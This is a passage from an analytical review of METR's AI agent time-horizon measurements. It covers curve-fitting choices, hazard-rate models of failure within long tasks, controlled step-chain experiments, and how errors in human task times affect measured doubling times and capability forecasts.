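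For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Other agents' results generally vary less. The standard curve gives a 50% horizon near the top of its range and an 80% horizon near the bottom, since the alternatives lower recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A symmetric margin of error around METR's figure would therefore be misleading.

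These changes mostly stay within the published confidence intervals, but that is weak reassurance when the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The reductions from using a different curve also cannot be added to those from correcting noisy human times, because both remove some of the same flattening. METR's noise correction brought the curves' 50% horizons much closer together.

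### Which curve predicts best

Barry compared the methods by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. For each agent and task family, Barry fitted the curve without that agent's results on that family, then predicted those results. Leaving out the whole family kept the agent's results on very similar tasks from influencing each prediction.

The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. Barry arrived at it while looking for a better penalty. Pulling each agent's slope towards the average might reduce noise, whereas pulling every slope towards zero made little sense. Predictions kept improving as Barry strengthened the pull towards the average, which at its limit gives every agent the same slope. An agent's individual slope apparently contains more noise than information about that agent.

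When all agents' curves share a slope, a few odd failures by one agent cannot change the slope of its curve on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 then has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. But every agent's 80% horizon becomes the same fraction of its 50% horizon, here about 19%, so it no longer shows whether one agent is more consistent than another.

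In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, the shared slope did worse than METR's standard curve on only one measure, which scores 50% horizons directly and counts every task equally. This is a reason for some caution, because the 50% horizon is the number people quote most.

Several other methods came close behind in Barry's test, including the Weibull curve, local linear regression and METR's standard curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* reports a clearer win for isotonic regression over METR's curve, with an average squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212, but isotonic regression was not among the leading methods in Barry's test. Isotonic curves are flexible, so they benefit especially from being fitted to tasks related to those they have to predict. How well they do therefore depends on whether a test keeps families of related tasks together. They also fall in steps, which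 makes the point where they cross 50% unstable, so *Improving Curve Fitting* takes horizons from the median of many resampled curves.

These tests give little evidence about the right-hand end of the curve for the strongest agents, because they average errors over the whole suite, in which long tasks are a small minority, and the held-out tasks are usually no longer than the ones used for fitting. A more direct test of extrapolation would be to fit the curves without any task of eight hours or more and then predict success on those tasks. Barry also spent little time on each method and warned that some might have poor settings or mistakes.

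### Beyond the longest tasks

No task in version 1.1 has a human time above 30 hours. At that length, the standard curve predicts a success rate of about 37% for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve falls to 20% at about 123 hours, or three working weeks, so most of its lower half describes tasks longer than any in version 1.1.

The logistic formula fills this gap by assuming symmetry. On a log scale of task length, the success rate falls from 80% to 50% over the same distance as from 50% to 20%. If failures on short tasks flatten the left side of the curve, the right side flattens too, and version 1.1 has no very long tasks whose results could correct this. A weaker agent would fail dozens of tasks well beyond its horizon, and those failures would make such a flat curve improbable.

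Few of the existing long tasks are too hard for agents. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and failed the other five on every run. These results are good evidence that the agent can often do work of this length, but poor evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops below half. The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 will help locate that point only to the extent that agents fail them.

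### Why there are no 99% horizons

Some work is worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 99% horizon would be useful. The logistic formula supplies one:

$$t_{99} = h\left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fitted curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. With Barry's altered results for tasks under 15 minutes, the estimate rises to about four minutes. A Cauchy curve through the agent's published 50% and 80% horizons would put its 99% horizon below a billionth of a second. At this level of reliability, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of formula.

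More runs of the same tasks would not solve the problem. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 300 about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score would barely suggest a true rate above 99%. SWAA has 66 tasks in total, and an agent that succeeds on only 97% of such tasks would pass all 66 about 13% of the time. The tasks must also be diverse, or the suite may not include the kind that the agent fails in practice.

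METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. They would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of the tasks had a wrong answer key or were impossible to solve, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. In a suite the size of SWAA, a single faulty question would keep every agent below 99%.

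## Whether failures build up within a task

A common explanation of the decline is that errors accumulate, since a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it never repairs. This explanation concerns what happens within a single task, but METR's curve compares different tasks, each with only one length.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave the explanation its simplest mathematical form. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its hazard is then constant, and its chance of success falls exponentially with human time $t$:

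$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from the half-life:

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

If success falls exponentially with task length, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes therefore implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, but did not test the fit formally. He preferred the exponential curve because it has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. An exponential curve would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks, all of which the agent had to get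 right, and if agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

Under a constant hazard, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, so agents' measured curves are flatter than an exponential. The curve for METR's human baseliners is flatter still. Their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and Ord noted that they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the result of halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that averaging over people of different ability had flattened their curve.

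### The apparent fall in the hazard

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve adds a shape parameter $k$ to the half-life model:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best agents and about 0.37 for people. Because the estimates were below 1 for every agent, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

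The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table gives success rates for a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Taken at face value, these fits contradict the idea that failures build up. They imply that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it understands the problem by then.

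But the fitted hazard can fall even if no task has a falling hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in every hour of human time, and half are hard, with a 50% risk in every hour. Within each task the risk never changes. An analyst who can't tell the two kinds apart sees only the average:

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the final hour |
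|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The apparent risk falls from 30% to 11% because the agent's successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages has $k = 0.70$, within the range Hamilton found for agents. Ord had written in a footnote to the 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, in which case averaging over them would make a constant hazard look like a declining one.

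METR's tasks differ in difficulty at any given length, so some pooling of this kind must occur. Random error in the human times also flattens the curve, which lowers the fitted $k$ further. The baseliners' low value of 0.37 is even harder to interpret, because their curve averages over people as well as tasks, and some of those people gave up early for reasons that had little to do with task length.

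### Why no curve can settle it

Zhao proved in November 2026 that a better curve would not help. The simplest case is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. Let each task have its own constant hazard $\lambda$, so that the agent's chance of success on it is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and let the hazards vary across tasks with density $he^{-h\lambda}$. The average success rate at length $t$ is then

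$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

which is METR's curve with a 50% horizon of $h$ and $\beta = 1$. A suite in which every task had a constant hazard could thus produce the published kind of curve exactly.

The general result uses a frailty model, a standard tool in survival analysis. Each task has a difficulty multiplier $Z$, its frailty, and the agent succeeds with probability

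$$p = \exp\!\big(-Z\,(t/s)^k\big)$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ is the shape within each task. The distribution of $Z$ is the same at every length. Zhao shows that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $k$ equal to or greater than $\beta$, given a suitable distribution of difficulty. A slope of 0.8 fits a hazard that falls within each task ($k = 0.8$), one that stays constant ($k = 1$) and one that rises ($k = 2$). The steeper the curve for a single task, the more the tasks have to differ for their average to come out equally flat.

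Within this model, only a rising hazard can produce a slope above 1. The slopes in the 2025 paper are about 0.8 to 1, too shallow to show a rising hazard. Adding more tasks would make the estimated curve more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, so we can measure how often those runs agree, which the average success rate doesn't show. If an agent's runs on a task nearly always all succeed or all fail, tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences can then explain much of the flatness of the average curve, and the curve for any single task must be steeper.

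This is why Zhao measures the gap between an agent's curve for one success and its curve for two successes in two runs. If the runs are independent given the task, the probability of two successes is the square of $p$, and

$$\exp\!\big(-2Z\,(t/s)^k\big) = \exp\!\big(-Z\,(2^{1/k}t/s)^k\big)$$

So succeeding twice at a task of length $t$ is as likely as succeeding once at an equally frail task of length $2^{1/k}t$. The two curves are therefore $1/k$ doublings of human time apart. The gap is one doubling if the hazard is constant, smaller if it rises and larger if it falls.

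For a curve with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls ($k = 0.8$), 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises ($k = 2$). These differences are modest, so the estimates below have wide intervals.

Zhao applied the method to both releases of METR's data. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence gave an interval entirely above one doubling, so nothing in the repeated runs supports a falling hazard. For strong agents (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits), many intervals lie entirely below one doubling. GPT-5's gap on the original suite was 0.27 doublings (interval 0.12 to 0.48), which corresponds to a $k$ of about 3.7.

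| Data used | Strong agents with the whole interval below one doubling, original suite | The same, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate possible | 0 of 6 |

Pairs from different batches matter because runs launched together may fail together, for instance when a server is down. Such failures make runs agree more than the task's difficulty alone would, which narrows the gap and looks like a rising hazard. On the original suite, the result still holds when only pairs from different batches are used. On version 1.1, only five strong agents have enough runs in separate batches for this check.

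Splitting the tasks by whether their human times were measured or estimated gives a more troubling result. Across the 20 agents Zhao could analyse in version 1.1, the median gap was 0.66 doublings on all tasks and 0.78 on tasks with measured times. On tasks with estimated times, where only 13 agents had enough data, it was 0.98, almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts. Splitting the suite leaves fewer tasks in each analysis, which widens the intervals. The wider intervals account for some of the zeros in the table, but they don't explain why the medians changed.

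Error in the human times could explain the difference between measured and estimated tasks. Zhao shows that classical error widens the gap, dividing it by the reliability ratio of the times, whereas Berkson error leaves it unchanged. With the spread of task lengths in the earlier worked example, the reliability ratio is 0.93 for times averaged over three baselines and 0.72 for estimates with classical error. A true gap of 0.72 doublings would then appear as 0.77 on measured tasks and 0.99 on estimated ones, very close to what Zhao found. On this account, the hazard rises in both groups, but noise in the estimated times hides the rise on those tasks.

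The agreement may be a coincidence. The gap on all tasks together is smaller than in either group, which suggests that something besides noise is involved. Estimated times are more common among long tasks, so the mix of tasks changes with length, and this can move the gap in either direction. Zhao considers measurement error and the mix of tasks possible explanations but has established neither. If the estimates have mainly Berkson error, the measurement-error explanation fails, so the 26 estimated times at the long end of the suite affect this question too.

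Even a perfectly measured gap would not directly show that agents become more likely to fail as they work. That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the first step, with more files to read or more constraints to remember, success falls steeply with length and Zhao's method gives a rising hazard, even if the risk of failure does not rise during the task. METR records only whether each run succeeded, and Zhao proves that such records cannot distinguish the two explanations unless the data contradict the assumption outright, for instance by showing that agents do better on longer tasks.

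### Experiments that set the length

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving a model the same work at two lengths. They measure length in steps, so they don't need data on how long humans take, and they can keep everything but length nearly constant.

Zhao's task is a chain of small calculations. The prompt contains a starting number $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and the model has to work out

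$$x_j = a_j\,x_{j-1} + b_j$$

for every step $j$. All the values stay between 0 and 9, so no single step is difficult. The 24-step version of each problem consists of exactly the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Zhao generated 100 problems and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, eight times on each problem at each length.

When the task ended at step 24, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs, or 87%. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800, or 72%. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 problems, better on 17 and the same on 18. Three further comparisons on the same model showed drops of 14, 13 and 10 percentage points.

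The assumption that a long task begins like a short one therefore does not hold here. In one of the repeat experiments, nearly all the extra failures came towards the end of the 24 steps that the short and long tasks shared. Among runs that were still correct at step 18, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

A 48-step task has longer lists in the prompt than a 24-step task and requires the model to produce more values. To separate the two effects, Zhao also gave the model both long and short lists with an instruction to output only the first 24 values. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, made almost no errors in 24 steps, so Zhao tested it at 48 and 96 steps. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered the share of runs in which the model got the steps common to both lengths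 right.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, without the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b don't add up exactly because of rounding, and a negative figure is an improvement. Longer input explains essentially all of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The extra input is tiny for current models, only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. It may do harm by making the right coefficient harder to find or by leading the model to reason at greater length, but the experiment doesn't show which.

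Part of the drop for gpt-oss-20b comes from runs that produced no readable answer, which made up 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps. Counting all of these as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

Failures also build up within the longer runs. If the hazard were constant or falling on every problem, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. For Qwen3-8B, the chance of completing all 48 was about 50 percentage points below that minimum on average. This comparison uses only runs of the same length, so it doesn't depend on how long and short tasks compare. However, it shows only that the hazard rises on some of the problems. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

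Zhao then analysed the chains as if they were horizon data, using only whether each run got every step right. In one experiment this gave a shape of about 7.5, compared with 4.2 measured within the runs. If METR's longer tasks are likewise harder from the start, the values of $k$ from METR's data exaggerate how fast the hazard rises.

### Why longer runs go wrong

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, the chance of having made no mistakes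 fell below 50% within 15 turns.

If a model's accuracy per step, $q$, is constant, it has a 50% chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln q$ steps. This is Ord's half-life counted in steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. However, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn fell as the turns went by.

They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

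Self-conditioning across turns can't explain Zhao's result, because each of Zhao's runs was a single reply from a model that reasoned first. Performance can also suffer without it when one prompt contains more work. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) combined several unrelated questions in one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell by about seven percentage points when ten of them shared a prompt. The researchers measured its accuracy on single questions in fresh runs, so regression to the mean doesn't account for the loss.

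Li and colleagues traced the problem to shorter reasoning. In a typical case, the amount of reasoning per question was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.54}$ for $n$ questions, so each of ten questions got about 29% of its usual amount. Questions that needed long reasoning on their own were affected most. This explanation doesn't fit Zhao's chains well, because Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step in the longer version, 195 tokens compared with 144.

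Other experiments contradict a constant hazard. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had leading models repeat one operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially for every model and task, collapsing suddenly around a characteristic length.

The hazard can even differ between parts of the same run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records while numbering them and flagging any it had seen before. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its errors in spotting repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In most of the late errors, it either missed a repeat from 150 or more steps back or flagged a new record as a repeat. It missed repeats at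 a fixed short distance no more often late in the run than early. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the number of steps already taken, the growing amount of text and the number of records to remember, so any of these could have caused the rise.

### From chains of steps to agent tasks

These experiments establish that length alone can lower success by more than a constant risk of failure per step would. That finding does not depend on errors in human times, the choice of tasks or the logistic formula. The experiments do not establish how much of the decline METR measured has the same cause.

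An agent on METR's tasks has a command line and a code interpreter. It could compute Zhao's chain or Sinha and colleagues' running total with a few lines of code, and length would then hardly matter. It can also run its program, see it fail and fix it, whereas in most of these experiments a single wrong value ruined a run. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no credit for self-correction, and that real tasks offer many possible actions and several correct plans. But they also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

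Steps are also hard to convert into human time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so the number of steps an agent takes depends partly on its mistakes. Success would therefore decline with steps taken even if all the tasks were equally long.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to lengthen realistic agent tasks in a controlled way. They inserted necessary steps or joined several tasks together in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. Success fell little with small extensions and then dropped sharply, at a point that differed greatly between the four areas. But the extensions also added subgoals and decisions, and the researchers attribute many of the failures to bad planning, so the drop reflects more complicated tasks as well as longer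 ones.

Agents sometimes fail long tasks because they run out of steps, without making any errors. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of lengthy web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the hard tasks perfectly when it could take 100 steps, and 76.5% when it could take 200. Its efficiency per step was about the same under both limits. Most of the runs that fell short at 100 steps had not finished, so a step limit can make success fall with task length even when the agent is still working well.

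Zhao proposes a test that would fit into existing benchmarks. A developer would build short and long versions of each task that start with the same work, choose a checkpoint in the shared part in advance, and record whether each run is still correct there. If runs were correct at the checkpoint equally often in both versions, the long tasks would not be harder from the start. Further checkpoints would show whether the risk of failure grows as the work goes on.

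## Whether the artefacts change the trend over time

Forecasters mostly use time horizons for their rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against each agent's release date. They found that 50% horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days), and 80% horizons every 204 days. An error in the human times affects these rates only if it changes the ratio between one agent's horizon and another's.

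### Level shifts and stretched scales

Suppose the recorded human time depends on the true human time $t$ as follows:

$$t_{\text{rec}} = c\,t^{\gamma}$$

If $\gamma = 1$, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor $c$, and so is every horizon. This level shift does not change the doubling time $D$, but it moves the date at which horizons reach any given length by $D\log_2 c$, so it matters less to a forecast when growth is faster. A tenfold error moves that date by 23 months if horizons double every 7 months, and by 12 months if they double every 3.6 months.

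In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss treats the gap between typical and average 80% horizons as a level shift and says that it changes forecasts by no more than about a year. But Moss's own figures give a delay of 20 months if horizons keep growing exponentially, with the 80% horizon reaching one month of work in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 on average. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, that delay corresponds to a factor of about 25 in horizon length.

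If $\gamma$ differs from 1, the error stretches or compresses the time scale. Each true doubling appears as $\gamma$ doublings, so the measured doubling time is $D/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1.2$, horizons that really double every 7 months appear to double every 5.8. The slope of the success curve also changes, from $\beta$ to $\beta/\gamma$, so the product of the slope and the growth rate stays the same. This product is the rate at which newer agents' log odds of success rise on a fixed task. Errors in the recorded times, however large, therefore don't affect the finding that newer agents do better on the same tasks, only the conversion of that improvement into hours.

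Random classical error also stretches the scale. It places an agent's log horizon $1/\lambda$ times as far from the suite's median task as it should be, where $\lambda$ is the reliability ratio. In the earlier worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.82 and the median task takes one hour. If true horizons double every 7 months, they grow from one hour to eight in 21 months. The measured horizons grow from one hour to 12.7, which is 3.67 doublings instead of three, so the measured doubling time is

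$$\lambda D = 0.82 \times 7 \approx 5.7 \text{ months}$$

This stretch speeds up the whole trend equally, and it affects 80% horizons as much as 50% horizons. It can't create an acceleration, because a straight line on the log scale stays straight. An apparent acceleration requires a distortion that grows with task length. Tweedie's formula, which gives the average true time behind a recorded one, shows where that happens. A small step in the true log horizon appears multiplied by approximately

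$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{d^2}{dW^2}\log f(W)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the error and $f$ is the density of recorded log times around the measured horizon. If tasks are spread evenly over the log scale, the second derivative is zero and growth looks right. Near the end of the suite, where the number of tasks starts to fall away, the second derivative is negative and growth looks too fast. An agent series that improved at a steady rate would thus appear to speed up on reaching the longest tasks. This agrees with METR's simulations, in which noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5.

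### The noise test of 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested how much random error could affect their forecast. They multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baselines, refitted the horizons and the trend, and noted when the trend reached one month of work, or 167 hours. They did this 10,000 times. For comparison, they also resampled the tasks, runs and agents, and varied the weights and the regularisation. Their central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. In January 2026 METR wrote that the added noise had "minimal impact on the results".

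The test adds noise to times that are already noisy, which corresponds to the first half of SIMEX, without the extrapolation back to exact times. It is still informative, because if more noise barely moves the trend, the noise already present probably hasn't moved it much either. Suppose that recorded log times are normally distributed and that 95% of the times lie within a 10,000-to-1 range, which gives the log times a variance of about 5.5. Adding the noise of a single baseline, with a variance of 0.61, then speeds up measured growth by 11%. If the baselined tasks had three baselines each, the noise already in the original suite had an average variance of about 0.3, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would be about 7.4 months with exact times.

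Independent random factors largely cancel across tasks, however, so the test could not reveal an error that all the long tasks share. METR replied that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so such an error could change the doubling time only slightly. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend. If the longest times were three times too long relative to the shortest, and the error grew evenly in between, the 13.3 doublings in that range would really be 11.7, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8. But over a tenfold range of task lengths, the same threefold error would make the true doubling time nearly twice the measured one, and recent growth covers a much narrower range than the growth since GPT-2.

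The test was also run when the best agent had a horizon of 110 minutes and the suite still had many longer tasks. When METR added noise in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon rose by more than half on average. ErnestScribbler has since found that doubling times are stable in more recent data too, but could not test whether the baseliners on harder tasks were more skilled, which would compress the scale. If people were 20% faster with every tenfold increase in task length, a measured doubling time of 4 months would fall to 3.6 months when measured against people of constant skill.

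### A benchmark where horizons doubled twice as fast

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, shows how much a distorted scale could affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 64-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

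The human times on SWE-bench Verified are annotators' guesses for engineers who already know the code. These guesses fall furthest below the times METR's contractors took when the issues are easiest. This makes weak agents' horizons too short by the contractors' standard and exaggerates the growth from weak agents to strong ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this may explain the short doubling time. If it explained the whole difference, $\gamma$ would be about 2, so annotators would guess four times as long for an issue that took a contractor twice as long.

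The four issues from METR's own repository show a similar pattern. The gap between contractors and maintainers was proportionally much larger on the five-minute issues than on the 20-minute one. Getting to know a project takes time even when the fix is small, so it adds proportionally more to short tasks. Four issues are too few to estimate $\gamma$, and the SWE-bench result could have other causes, such as companies training their models heavily on this kind of work.

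A doubling time thus depends on whose time is used to measure task length. The faster growth on SWE-bench Verified may be more relevant to how much of an experienced maintainer's work agents can take over, if the annotators accurately guessed how long the tasks take. On short tasks, METR's contractors also spent much of their time reading instructions, which compresses the scale and makes growth look slower than it would if only the work were timed.

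### The reported acceleration

Kwa and colleagues noticed early signs that growth was speeding up. Measured without the SWAA tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than they did on the full suite from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's o3 also lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about version 1.1 of the suite, reports doubling times of about 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and 3 months for those released in 2025 alone. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every 7 months, and more than tenfold if they double every 3.5 months.

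The new tasks account for part of this increase. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about 4.0 doublings in 21 months, or one every 5.2 months. On version 1.1, the same two agents have horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which gives 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Two agents are a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison shows that changing the tasks can speed up measured growth by almost half, even with the same agents.

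Errors near the end of the suite affect the trend most when it is measured over a short period. The table reduces the last agent's horizon in each of three periods by the amount METR (2026) suggested for noisy human times, about 30% but possibly as much as 60%. The doubling times come from the first and last agents only. The top row uses METR's statement that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its 2025 paper.

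| Period and measured growth | Doubling time as measured | Last horizon 30% shorter | Last horizon 60% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months, sixfold growth | 3.5 months | 4.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Two years, one doubling every 4 months | 4.0 months | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Six years, one doubling every 7 months | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 8.0 months |

In the most extreme case, the correction removes all of the 2025 acceleration but barely changes the trend since 2019. A regression over many agents would change less if only the last agent needed correcting.

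In January 2026, METR reported a related concern from one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's researchers systematically overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. If the times that determine the latest horizon were double the true times and the earlier horizon were right, the sixfold growth would really be threefold, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. If they were half the true times, the growth would be twelvefold, with a doubling time of 2.5 months.

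Chance alone is unlikely to produce an error that large. With a log standard deviation of 1.05 and independent errors, the average over 26 estimates would typically be off by about 23%. A twofold error would require either a bias that the estimators share, such as allowing too much time for complications, or regression to the mean among estimates with classical error. For tasks that people did complete, timing only successful attempts has the opposite effect and makes growth look slower. In the earlier example with an eight-hour limit, if an agent's true horizon rose from two hours to eight, the measured horizon would rise from 1.9 hours to 4.3, which is 1.2 doublings instead of two.

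The 80% horizons provide a partial check, because noise among the suite's longest tasks lengthens strong agents' 50% horizons much more than their 80% ones. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader thought that 80% horizons had returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3, and another noted that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lies on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. A third thought the gap between the 50% and 80% trends suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. That is a reasonable reading, but METR's regularisation mistake, which was still in the code at the time, also widened the gap, as do failures on very easy tasks.

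Evidence that doesn't use METR's human times also suggests that progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, and Nguyen and Fithian note that it doesn't tie ability to any outside scale such as human time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the index's growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024, which errors in timing tasks could not cause. METR also found in July 2025 that horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months, similar to the four months on its own tasks since 2024. Some acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size in hours depends on the human times for the long tasks.

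### Growth curves that agree only about the past

To test whether METR's data show exponential growth or something faster, Moss used an item-response model that relates agents' ability to their release dates by one of four curves. With the linear curve, ability rises steadily and horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic curve and the power law allow faster growth, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fit version 1.1 about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities are almost equally accurate.

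The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of work, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year length matters in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
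| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data did not constrain that date, so the estimate only reflected Moss's prior assumptions.

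A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would rule out some of the shapes and favour the linear curve or a slightly steeper power law. Moss then added the older data, and the scores still differed by only about three points, although every smooth curve fit poorly around a bend in the trend before version 1.1's agents. METR's results page reports that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is consistent with Moss's result, because METR's straight line adds the same number of minutes every year, which is far slower growth than in any of Moss's curves except the saturating one.

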